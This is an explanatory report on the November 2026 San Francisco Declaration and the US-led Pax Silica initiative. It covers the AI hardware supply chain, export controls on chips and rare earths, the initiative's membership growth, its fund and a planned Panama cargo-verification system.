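# The San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, signed by ten Pax Silica governments in November 2026

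## The AI supply chain and why governments try to protect it

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, a joint statement on protecting the technologies and infrastructure that AI depends on. The United States signed alongside the United Kingdom and Australia, four Asian countries (India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) and three in the Middle East (Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates). They met in San Francisco at a retreat of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative begun in December 2025 on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals.

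The US State Department uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) here where most readers would expect "AI". It says no country can secure the technology's foundations alone, as reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). That claim rests on the structure of the supply chain. Its many stages are spread across different countries, and a few suppliers dominate several of those stages.

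### From the mine to the data centre

The AI supply chain includes everything needed to build and run AI, starting with minerals. Silicon, the main material in chips, is common, but other ingredients are scarcer or harder to refine. Gallium is used in power and radio chips, germanium in optical fibre, and copper in nearly every piece of electrical equipment. Rare earths, a group of 17 metallic elements, are used in permanent magnets for hard drives, cooling fans and the motors that position silicon wafers inside chip-making machines.

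China dominates this end of the chain, and its share of the rare earth industry grows with each step after mining. It mines about 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and makes almost 95% of the finished permanent magnets, according to *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris. The step between is refining, which separates and purifies the metals. China's share of refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025 because new projects in the United States and Malaysia raised production, the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) reports.

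By contrast, refining of most other minerals became more concentrated. Excluding rare earths, the leading refining country's average share rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to the IEA. Over those two years, Indonesia was the top refiner of nickel, and China was the top refiner of the other main energy minerals. The IEA's 2025 outlook listed China as the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals.

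Opening mines elsewhere does little about this on its own. By 2035, existing and planned refineries outside the dominant supplier could handle about two-thirds of the rare earths that mines in the same regions should produce, and planned magnet output comes to only one-third. Some of the mined material would presumably still go to China for processing. The IEA estimates that refineries outside the dominant supplier cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to operate. A private company that builds one bears extra costs that its Chinese competitors do not, while everyone downstream benefits from having a second source.

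Later in the supply chain, the stages with few suppliers are mostly in the United States and its partner countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short wavelengths of light to print the finest circuit patterns. American and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment in a chip plant. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI processors, and TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. They include the H200, a powerful processor for training and running AI models.

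AI processors need fast memory beside them, called high-bandwidth memory. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. Packaging plants then join the processor and memory into one unit. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, from the Washington think tank ORF America, lists this packaging among the vulnerable parts of the physical supply chain, along with logistics and mineral refining.

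Manufacturers mount the finished units in servers, and operators install thousands of these servers in data centres. A company in one country can rent computing power from a data centre in another. Data centres also need a great deal of electricity, and the equipment that delivers it is made with minerals. Materials such as copper make up 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables, and the IEA expects copper supply to fall about 25% short of demand in 2035.

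The stages of the supply chain depend on shipping, so one blockage can disrupt several of them. In 2026, conflict in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz and disrupted supplies of sulphur and of helium, which chip plants use for cooling. Half of the world's seaborne sulphur trade passes through the strait, and refiners need sulphuric acid made from it to process copper, cobalt, nickel and rare earths. China responded to the shortage in May by curbing its exports of sulphuric acid, and for some minerals acid overtook energy as the largest processing cost.

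### US export controls on advanced chips

An accident, a war or a government decision can interrupt supply at any of these points. Two governments have deliberately interrupted supply on a large scale, and their measures are the main reason ministries now treat the AI supply chain as a security matter.

The United States moved first. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Export controls are national rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or knowledge abroad, or require a licence for it. The restrictions, which BIS tightened in later years, were meant to keep China from training the strongest AI models on American hardware.

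These controls apply outside the United States because the US government claims authority over chips that foreign plants make with American technology. This is how it can decide who buys a processor from a factory in Taiwan. The controls also depend on who owns the buyer. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for any customer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

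The government has varied how strictly it applies these controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker processor that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, then reversed the decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). A bigger change, on 15 January 2026, covered the H200. Until then BIS had applied a presumption of denial, refusing a licence unless the exporter could show good reason for an exception. It now judges each application on its merits. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, sets out the conditions: the exporter must certify that enough chips remain for American buyers, have an independent party in the United States test the chips, and check who the customer is and who could use the chips remotely. The government also collects a 25%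 tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

This opening led to some trade, but the trade had stalled by late 2026. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the same generation as the H200 in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped but gave no reason. By then the Chinese government had restricted imports of the H200 itself, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology.

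Nvidia's most advanced chips remain off limits to China. On 16 November, the day after the signing, BIS also targeted the rental of computing power with a rule that requires overseas data centres serving companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users. The rule also adds licence requirements for chip sales to five countries where BIS sees a raised risk of diversion, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). One of the five is Singapore, which had just signed the declaration. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain the new licences, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

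### Chinese export controls on rare earths

China's strongest means of pressure is at the other end of the chain, in raw materials. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven heavy rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. Some carmakers outside China had to cut or temporarily stop production. By 2026 dysprosium and terbium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China.

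In October 2025 the Chinese government added more elements to the list and announced that it would also control products made abroad if they contained Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese processing technology. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States had long used the same kind of extraterritorial control on semiconductors. The IEA estimates that full enforcement could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. The figure covers output that relies on these materials in the car, high-tech, defence and energy industries, so it measures exposure rather than expected losses. The 2025 stoppages that the agency describes were at car plants, so the danger to AI hardware remains largely an inference.

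The October measures never took full effect. China suspended them for a year after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and on 9 November 2026 its Ministry of Commerce extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Global Rift notes that the separate licensing rules of April 2025 are still in force, so exporters of the seven heavy rare earths must apply case by case whatever happens to the October measures in January.

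A third Chinese measure affects chips more directly. In 2024 China generally banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony with both civilian and military uses. It suspended that ban for a year in November 2025, and on 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Sales to US military users remain illegal. The ten governments signed the declaration in San Francisco nine days before the extension, when the suspension had less than two weeks left and the pause on the October rare earth controls had less than two months.

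### Economic security and economic coercion

The Pax Silica texts repeatedly use a few official terms for this situation. Economic security means a country's ability to keep getting the goods, technology and services it needs without another government being able to cut them off or demand policy changes in exchange. The ten signers consider it fundamental to national security. Economic coercion is the use of trade, supplies or investment to pressure another government into changing its policy. The signers name it as a problem to address, along with "non-market policies and practices", meaning state subsidies, directed overcapacity and similar measures that distort competition. The text does not mention China, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) observes, though officials usually use these phrases with China in mind.

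Whether a measure counts as coercion depends largely on who is describing it. US officials present the chip controls as a matter of national security. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, similarly told the Global Times that China's mineral controls safeguard national security and help prevent greater international instability. Both countries use licences, lists of forbidden users and claims of authority over goods made abroad. One possible test of coercion is whether a government lifts a control in return for a concession on something else. By that test, both sides' controls look coercive, since the Chinese suspensions and the American easing on the H200 followed meetings between the two presidents.

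A country that depends on either of them can respond in similar ways, by building stockpiles, finding second sources and making agreements with other buyers and suppliers. Stockpiles are fairly cheap. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would have a net cost of under $900 million a year for all countries outside the dominant supplier. New supply costs more, about $60 billion over ten years for magnet rare earths alone, and a new refinery needs customers who will stay when Chinese prices fall. This gives governments a reason to act together, since one country may have the ore, another the refining skill and a third the factories that buy the magnets.

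### Why a declaration and not a treaty

Governments that want to act together can bind themselves by treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, and requires the parties to carry it out in good faith. A state that breaks a treaty is legally responsible to the other parties. Legislatures usually take part in approving treaties. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, and British ministers must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it.

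A non-binding declaration is a public statement of shared aims that creates no legal duties, though a signer that ignores it may lose goodwill. Parties to a treaty write that they "shall" do something, whereas the founding declaration of Pax Silica, in the copy on a Lithuanian government website, uses "we understand", "we believe" and "we intend". The signers of the San Francisco Declaration similarly "affirm" that protecting technology and infrastructure is a shared endeavour, and they propose working groups to settle the practical details.

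Governments choose declarations because they are quick and a US president can join one without a Senate vote. Signatories don't have to change any laws on the day they sign, which makes it easier for countries that trade heavily with China to take part. Declarations also suit a field where the rules change often. US policy on a single family of Nvidia chips changed several times in two years, so a treaty listing forbidden products would have been out of date before most parliaments had considered it.

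A declaration cannot by itself make any signer adopt an export control or spend money. Bureaucracy Times notes that the San Francisco text leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments. Some US senators would prefer to compel allies, and ABC News reports that Senate bills include proposals to make countries such as the Netherlands and Japan match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration, but the Netherlands, the home of ASML, did not.

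## December 2025 to July 2026: Pax Silica is founded and grows

Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace") began on 12 December 2025, eleven months before the San Francisco meeting, when seven governments signed a short founding declaration at a summit in Washington. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank.

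### The Washington summit

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, convened the summit, and the National Security Council took part. A briefing note by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, lists the other governments due to attend: the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, came as guests. Australia sent senior officials instead of a minister, and Singapore sent a permanent secretary from its digital ministry (MDDI, 2025).

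The seven signers of the Pax Silica Declaration were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Australian Department of Industry published the list in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) the day after the summit.

Other accounts disagree, mostly about whether the Netherlands and the UAE were founding signatories. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists both as founding signatories. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the European policy think tank CEPA, also treats the UAE as one. But Fortune's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (2025) lists both as non-signatories that joined the first discussions, and cites an academic at the National University of Singapore who sees them as an "outer ring" of contributors. The UAE signed in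 January 2026 and the Netherlands in June, which supports Fortune's account.

BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* lists Israel among the countries that attended without signing. This looks like a mistake, because the Australian department and the Hudson Institute's notice for a talk by Helberg, *Pax Silica* (2026), list Israel as a founding signer. Some sources date the signing to 11 December. A photograph in The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* shows Helberg and the Japanese ambassador, Shigeo Yamada, signing on that day, so at least one signature may have come before the summit.

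### Jacob Helberg

Helberg had been in office for less than two months. He was born in France in 1989 to an American father and a French mother, and moved to the United States for university. He worked at Google, where his job included countering foreign interference on the company's platforms, and left in early 2020 to write a book, *The Wires of War* (2021). Bean explains in *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* that the book describes competition with China on two levels: a "front-end" contest over information and narratives, and a "back-end" contest over the development of technology itself. Helberg considers the back-end contest, which covers computing power, AI and their supply chains, to be the decisive one. Pax Silica is largely an attempt to organise allies for that contest.

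Helberg came to the State Department as a campaigner on Chinese technology, not a diplomat. In 2023 he joined the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and became an adviser to Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir. He spoke with more than 100 lawmakers about the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. He also founded the Hill and Valley Forum, a group of venture capitalists and lawmakers concerned about China's effect on the American technology industry. He had donated mainly to Democrats before giving $2 million to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. Trump announced Helberg's nomination that December.

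Helberg compared Pax Silica to the Group of Seven, BowerGroupAsia reports, and said that no other grouping exists specifically to manage the AI economy. He also describes it as part of a wider US economic strategy to rebalance trade, stabilise conflict zones, rebuild American industry and secure supply chains, according to Lokmat Times.

His public tone on China was milder than his record might suggest. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports that at a briefing after the summit he presented Pax Silica as cooperation among its members rather than a way to penalise outsiders such as China. The State Department defended American chip exports to China at the same briefing.

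### What the founding declaration commits members to

The founding declaration is about 500 words long, and much of it describes the world instead of prescribing action. The members agree that AI is reorganising the world economy and that it will increase demand for energy, minerals, hardware and infrastructure. They encourage partnerships in eight areas:

- software applications and platforms
- frontier foundation models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models
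- connectivity and network infrastructure
- computing power and semiconductors
- advanced manufacturing
- transport and logistics
- mineral refining and processing
- energy

Mining is not on the list, although the words "including, but not limited to" allow for it. Starting with refining makes some sense, since China dominates refining more than it does mining.

The operative part consists of intentions. Members want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and find suppliers that follow fair market practices. They believe they should coordinate to protect private investment from overcapacity and dumping (selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices). They also intend to cooperate on investment security, which usually involves screening foreign investors who want to buy into sensitive companies. Finally, they seek to build trusted cables, data centres and other networks.

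Members come closest to a promise when they say they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The United States would have to provide most of that access. This is probably the most attractive line in the text for a country without its own chip designers or leading AI companies.

In another sentence of the founding text, members recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" that protect "sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure" from undue access, influence or control. Ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration on both categories in November 2026. The word "respective" means that each government keeps its own export controls and investment rules, so it could cooperate fully on enforcement without adopting any new restrictions.

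The declaration has no budget, deadlines, secretariat or voting procedure, though a Pax Silica Fund came later. It sets no criteria for admission and does not define a trusted partner. It does not require members to help if another government cuts off a member's supplies, the situation that originally worried ministries. MDDI calls the text non-binding.

### A sharper version of the text

NE Global printed a different text as the complete declaration. It includes a paragraph citing President Trump's call for "a new era of international economic diplomacy". The Australian copy and the one on the Lithuanian government's site both lack this paragraph. Most of the other differences are in how directly the wording refers to China.

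| Subject | NE Global | Australian Department of Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies to reduce | "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| Market distortions | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Undue access, influence or control | "by countries or entities of concern" | no actor specified |
| Non-market policies and practices | "of third countries" | no country specified |
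| Networks to build and deploy | "only trusted information networks" | "trusted information networks" |

The Australian copy is the better guide to what members signed. It comes from a signatory, and the Lithuanian copy matches it except for one phrase, "enhancing investment security" where the Australian copy has "cooperating on investment security". NE Global does not say where its version came from, but a garbled passage about networks free from control "of countries with countries or entities of concern" suggests it was an unfinished draft.

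If it was a draft, negotiators removed the reference to Trump and nearly every phrase aimed at China before the signing. Deleting "only" may have had the largest practical effect. Governments that intended to deploy only trusted networks would have had to consider excluding Chinese equipment. Under the signed wording, they can seek to build some trusted networks and leave the rest as they are. Some commentary still uses the harder wording. CEPA, for instance, describes the initiative as a response to "countries of concern", a phrase absent from the Australian copy.

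### From seven signatories to 25

The softer text probably made it easier for other governments to join. The table gives the accessions up to the end of July 2026.

| Date | New signatories |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| 12 January 2026 | Qatar |
| 14 January | United Arab Emirates |
| 20 February | India |
| 17 March | Sweden |
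| 16 April | Finland |
| 17 April | Philippines |
| 6 May | Norway |
| 23–26 June | European Union, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama |
| 31 July | Italy |

Some lists date Qatar's signing to 13 January, but The Cradle's *‘Historic milestone’: Qatar formally joins US-led Pax Silica declaration* (2026) quotes a State Department statement of 12 January that Qatar had signed "today".

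India's absence in December had caused some embarrassment at home. Opposition politicians and commentators asked why a country with a growing chip industry was not in the group, and others worried that it had missed a chance to work with like-minded countries. India signed on the last day of the AI summit it was hosting. Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, had foreseen that India might join, but not so soon.

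Countries with minerals and industrial sites joined Pax Silica in the spring. Norway's ambassador in Washington signed for Norway, which the State Department expects to help develop new mineral supplies, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). The Philippines joined with plans for an industrial hub.

The largest group joined during a second Washington summit in late June. According to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), Helberg announced at the summit that the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had joined and that five more countries would sign that week. Greece may have signed some weeks earlier, since the Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* lists it among fifteen members that do not yet include Germany, the Netherlands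 or the EU.

The date the EU joined is also slightly uncertain. RANE's *Brussels Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica Alliance* (2026), citing the Financial Times, dates the EU's joining to 23 June. A Lithuanian government memo dates the signature to 25 June, the day the European Commission published *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

Counts for the June summit also differ. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau spoke of nine new signatories, according to Focus Taiwan (2026), while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) refers to ten new countries. Some published lists add El Salvador, Paraguay and Portugal. Part of the confusion may come from a separate statement on AI that nearly three dozen countries signed the same week, which favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government could sign that statement without joining Pax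 Silica. Estonia did so and became an observer, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). If ten members joined in June, Italy's signature in July brings the total to the 25 that ITIF counts.

Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but is not a signatory. Focus Taiwan describes it as a participant, and Taiwan's deputy minister of digital affairs attended the June summit. Canada is an observer.

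As of early December 2026, Italy seems to be the most recent signatory, but at least two other countries may follow. In August a US envoy invited Bangladesh. Later that month Lithuania's foreign ministry proposed joining, as the Lithuanian Government Chancellery's *Dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis kritinių mineralų ir retųjų žemės elementų* (2026) records. According to the memo, membership would attract investment and help Lithuania's laser and photonics companies enter chip supply chains.

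### The European and Dutch debates

The EU had been only a guest in December, and its accession was more contested than most. In early June 2026 COREPER, the committee of member states' ambassadors in Brussels, authorised the Commission to make EU participation official. *Binding Without Debating* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) objects that the European Parliament held no debate beforehand, that nobody published an impact assessment, and that nobody considered the accession together with Europe's exposure to a new US law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar.

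"Binding" is too strong a word for this text, which partly explains why there was no parliamentary debate. The EU can join a political declaration without the approval procedure that many of its treaties need. The criticism still has some force, because officials can use a non-binding declaration to justify later decisions on trade or technology, when Parliament may have less room to object to the general direction.

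Critics feared that by joining Pax Silica, the EU would lose some of its freedom to set its own policies on export controls and semiconductors. Supporters expected more resilient supply chains, and the Commission stressed new opportunities for European business. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) quotes the AI strategist Nina Schick, who thinks the EU is right to ally with the United States because it and its partners are already building the AI order.

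Critics could cite some of Helberg's own statements. He promotes "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to "digital sovereignty", the idea that a country should control its own digital infrastructure and rules. He believes digital sovereignty could lead to "synchronized mediocrity", according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*. Many European governments want digital sovereignty, so joining meant working with an official who opposes one of their goals. The declaration mentions neither concept.

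The issue for the Netherlands was narrower and involved one company, ASML. Washington wanted the country in the group because of ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* observes. Some Dutch officials and industry representatives worried in June that membership would bring further limits on technology exports to China and damage ASML's business. The founding text requires no such limits. But American pressure on ASML does not depend on Pax Silica, and the Senate bills that would make the Netherlands match US restrictions would apply whether or not the Dutch had signed. Membership may give the Dutch government another place to argue its case, but may also make it more awkward to refuse.

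### What early assessments said it needed

Pax Silica's obvious predecessor was the Minerals Security Partnership, which the Biden administration launched in 2022. It brought together 14 countries and the EU to support mining and processing projects. Helberg says Pax Silica differs because it started with suppliers, not buyers, and gives governments direct contact with the companies that design and make the technology. Pax Silica also covers the whole AI supply chain, while the partnership dealt with minerals. The two are more alike than he suggests, because many governments belong to both and refineries in either framework need committed buyers. NE Global noted in December 2025 that the older partnership was still active and adding partners. Bean, writing for ORF America, wants Pax Silica to build on such initiatives instead of working alongside them.

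Early reviewers generally supported Pax Silica's aim but doubted how it would be carried out. The Lowy Institute found that the December summit had set a clear purpose but left implementation vague, and saw an opportunity for Australia to shape the details. CEPA was more critical, finding the membership criteria unclear and the commitments vague. It also doubted that an "America First" government could reassure partners that they would share in the gains.

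*Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security*, published in The Strategist by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), gave the most practical advice. It calls the initiative "an enabling framework" that gives governments political permission to tackle problems they have long put off, and argues that what the signatories do will matter more than how many there are. It recommends that Australia choose a few areas, such as mineral processing and energy for computing, and negotiate co-investment and offtake agreements, in which a customer commits in advance to buy a plant's output. This approach seems right for refineries in particular, given their higher costs outside China. The article adds that Australia must also align its permits and energy policy with technology companies' timetables.

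The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* considers the initiative novel, though not the first attempt of its kind. It also warns that foreign companies appeared to be shut out of the American programme for exporting AI technology. If so, partners would be helping to secure a supply chain while American companies won most of the resulting business, which would be hard to reconcile with the founding declaration's language about complementary strengths.

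ORF America made a similar point after the June summit, by which time Pax Silica had many more members. It argued that without clear benefits, partners could choose less secure AI systems, which would weaken the effort to keep China and Russia from dominating the technology. It found that Pax Silica had produced few tangible results, one of them a training initiative with Stanford University, and urged the Trump administration to start carrying out projects with private companies.

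## March to November 2026: the money and projects behind Pax Silica

After the June summit, ORF America criticized Pax Silica for having few tangible results. The State Department had already announced a $250 million fund intended to produce such results, and in July it invited bids for a cargo-verification system in Panama. The Philippine government had also agreed to develop an industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. These projects are the closest Pax Silica has come to backing its declarations with money, software and factories, but all were still at an early stage in November 2026.

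### The Pax Silica Fund

Helberg first described the money on 23 March 2026 as an American contribution to an investment consortium for energy and critical minerals. The other participants would include the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and two state-owned investors, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). Helberg said that the United States would administer the consortium, which would bring together up to $1 trillion in assets under management.

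Assets under management are everything an investor manages, including money already invested elsewhere, so the figure shows how large the participants are but gives little indication of how much they will contribute. The administration has also given a target of $4 trillion. Tom's Hardware calls that number aspirational and calculates that the American contribution would be 0.00625% of it.

On 26 March the State Department formally announced the Pax Silica Fund. The department "intends, working with Congress, to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance funding", according to the statement quoted by LatestLY. The money would support mineral extraction and processing, infrastructure, and factories that help secure the supply of semiconductors. Mining is therefore eligible, although the founding declaration does not list it as an area for partnership.

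The two announcements probably concern the same $250 million, but they suggest different uses for it. A consortium of investors expects a return, while foreign assistance often takes the form of grants. The department has since described the fund as seed money for pilot projects that should attract private and allied investors. The fund would have to attract a lot of investment, because the IEA's estimate for new magnet rare earth supply alone is $60 billion over ten years, 240 times the size of the fund.

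Before a federal agency can spend money it has announced, Congress must appropriate it by passing a law that lets the agency spend up to a certain amount for a certain purpose. The agency then obligates the money by signing a contract or grant that legally commits the government to pay. After that it pays, often in instalments as the work proceeds. Congress can take back money that an agency has not yet obligated. Bureaucracy Times examined public records and could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated, or how much the department had obligated or paid.

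The formal call for bids on the Panama project, the U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), states that the fund includes money Congress had already appropriated, and labels the source "CHIPS/ITSI". An older call for bids, the department's *Foreign Assistance Leveraged for Cybersecurity Operational Needs (FALCON)* (2024), gives the label in full. It refers to the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip production, and to the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund.

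The Panama money comes from the 2023 and 2025 budget years, which both ended before Pax Silica existed. Some of the fund is therefore older money under a new name, and the department can spend it without another vote in Congress. It is unclear how much of the $250 million comes from this source. As of mid-November, part of the fund had been appropriated, and there was no public sign that any of it had moved beyond that stage.

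Congress had not settled the 2027 budget either. The administration asked for $37.79 billion for the State Department and related programmes, 26.8% less than in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a $49.21 billion bill in July. By mid-October the Senate had not introduced its own version, and a stopgap law was funding agencies at roughly their 2026 levels until 11 December.

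In its explanatory statement for 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee calls on the State Department to write a strategy that covers Pax Silica, foreign AI technologies and supply chains, cooperation with other countries on economic security, and US interests, Bureaucracy Times reports. Explanatory statements are not law, but agencies usually follow them because the same committee helps to decide their next budget. The strategy may not reveal much about the money, since the department could describe its goals and partners in detail without naming any recipients or payments.

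Tom's Hardware reports that the State Department has piloted a "concierge" service to speed up allied governments' purchases of American AI chips. This service for members needs little money and is a modest step towards the founding declaration's offer of access to the full range of AI technology.

### How the Silicon Highway would work

The clearest attempt to spend from the fund is the Silicon Highway, a system for checking and tracking the goods that AI depends on, starting in Panama. Customs officers normally judge a shipment largely by paperwork prepared by the shipper or its agent. The State Department wants officers to have better evidence of where the goods came from, who handled them and whether they comply with the rules. Honest shippers would get faster clearance in return.

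The department's call for bids describes a process with roughly five steps:

1. The system collects the filings that customs rules already require, such as cargo manifests and advance security declarations. Shippers can add optional documents, such as commercial invoices.
2. AI software compares these records, looks for anomalies and gives the shipment a risk score. Customs, tax and port authorities receive the results.
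3. A preclearance service adds physical evidence, including X-ray images and high-resolution photographs. AI models check whether the goods match their description, whether the quantity is right and whether anything in the container has an unexpected density.
4. Goods that pass can qualify for a registry of known parties and trusted shippers. Customs authorities in participating countries would give shipments on the registry "Fast Lane" processing.
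5. A cryptographically signed log records each event between the freight facility and the destination port.

In a signed log, each handler signs an entry with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who made the entry and whether someone has altered it since, which makes a shipment's history hard to rewrite later. But a dishonest handler can still sign a false entry, so the X-rays and photographs matter as much as the cryptography, because they show whether the record matches the actual cargo.

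The department eventually wants to track goods from the mine through the chip plant to where they are used. This tracking could help the United States enforce its export controls, for example by showing where a shipment of AI processors left its declared route. The call for bids focuses more on trade and on competition with other governments' logistics systems. It describes the Silicon Highway as an alternative to an "insecure national transportation and logistics platform" run by strategic competitors. This probably refers to LOGINK, a Chinese state platform that collects shipping data from ports in many countries.

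The U.S. Department of State's *Questions and Answers* (2026) required the platform to connect the systems that customs authorities, port operators and shippers already use. It specified no preferred technical standard for linking the platform to the Panama Canal Authority and Panamanian customs, so applicants had to propose one. Their choice could affect which other companies' products work with the platform later.

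### The Panama contract

The department had about $50 million available and expected to make one to three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, so a single winner could receive all of it. Only American companies, non-profits and universities could lead a bid. The work would normally last 24 months, after which the department expected someone other than the US government to pay for the system.

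The department would run a pilot in Panama first. If it succeeded, the department would choose more countries after about 12 months. Its list of 21 priority countries and economies includes Taiwan, Indonesia, Vietnam and Turkey, none of which has signed the founding declaration. The companies that win the first phase would also carry out the second, without a new competition.

The call for bids appeared in July, but the department did not announce the project publicly until 12 August, when it said it "seeks to commit up to $50 million", as quoted in PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*. Questions were due that same day and applications eight days later, on 20 August, which left little time for bidders who had heard about the project late. One applicant asked for an extension to 8 September, citing the project's size and complexity, but the department refused.

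Work was due to start on 30 September. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not verify that the department had chosen a recipient, obligated any money or begun work. It said an award could exist without appearing in public records. The department had promised to notify unsuccessful applicants by 30 November.

The official listing, the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs' *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), gives the expected funding as $0 and the maximum award as $50 million. The $0 may only mean that nobody filled in the field. Even so, the $50 million was never a firm commitment, because the department had made the awards subject to the availability of funds and reserved the right to reject every proposal.

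### Data access, errors and excluded shippers

The platform would combine commercial records from many companies, including rivals, and Bureaucracy Times asks who would be able to see them. A freight company that saw a competitor's manifests and invoices could learn a lot about that competitor's customers. One applicant noted that the winning bidder, or a company it owns, might ship goods or act as a customs broker, and would then be helping to score its competitors' cargo. The department replied that applicants must disclose such conflicts of interest, and that it would settle any safeguards in the terms of the award. Those terms were not public by mid-November, so outsiders could not judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

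Errors are a second concern. A false alarm delays a legitimate shipment, and a missed anomaly could give a smuggler faster clearance. The department suggests counting how many shipments the system screens, preclears and flags, but those totals would not show how often it was wrong. To find out, inspectors would have to open a random sample of containers, including some that the AI had rated as safe.

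The consequences for shippers outside the registry depend on how customs authorities use it. Bureaucracy Times points out that the AI would have no legal power to admit or reject cargo, because customs decisions remain subject to national law. But if most large companies join the fast lane, a company outside it could lose business even if no official rejects its goods. Small exporters may find it harder to supply the extra documents and images. The department's description of the programme explains how goods qualify for the registry but includes no procedure for appealing against exclusion.

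### The plan for New Clark City

The largest physical project is a planned 4,000-acre (about 1,600-hectare) hub in the Philippines, which joined Pax Silica in April 2026 but did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. The site is in New Clark City, a planned city in Tarlac province on land that was once part of a US military reservation. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) compares its area to 3,000 football fields. The hub would house chip and electronics factories and data centres, and could later expand to other parts of the AI supply chain. One of the five working groups proposed in San Francisco covers secure industrial hubs. Officials have also discussed an industrial park in Israel.

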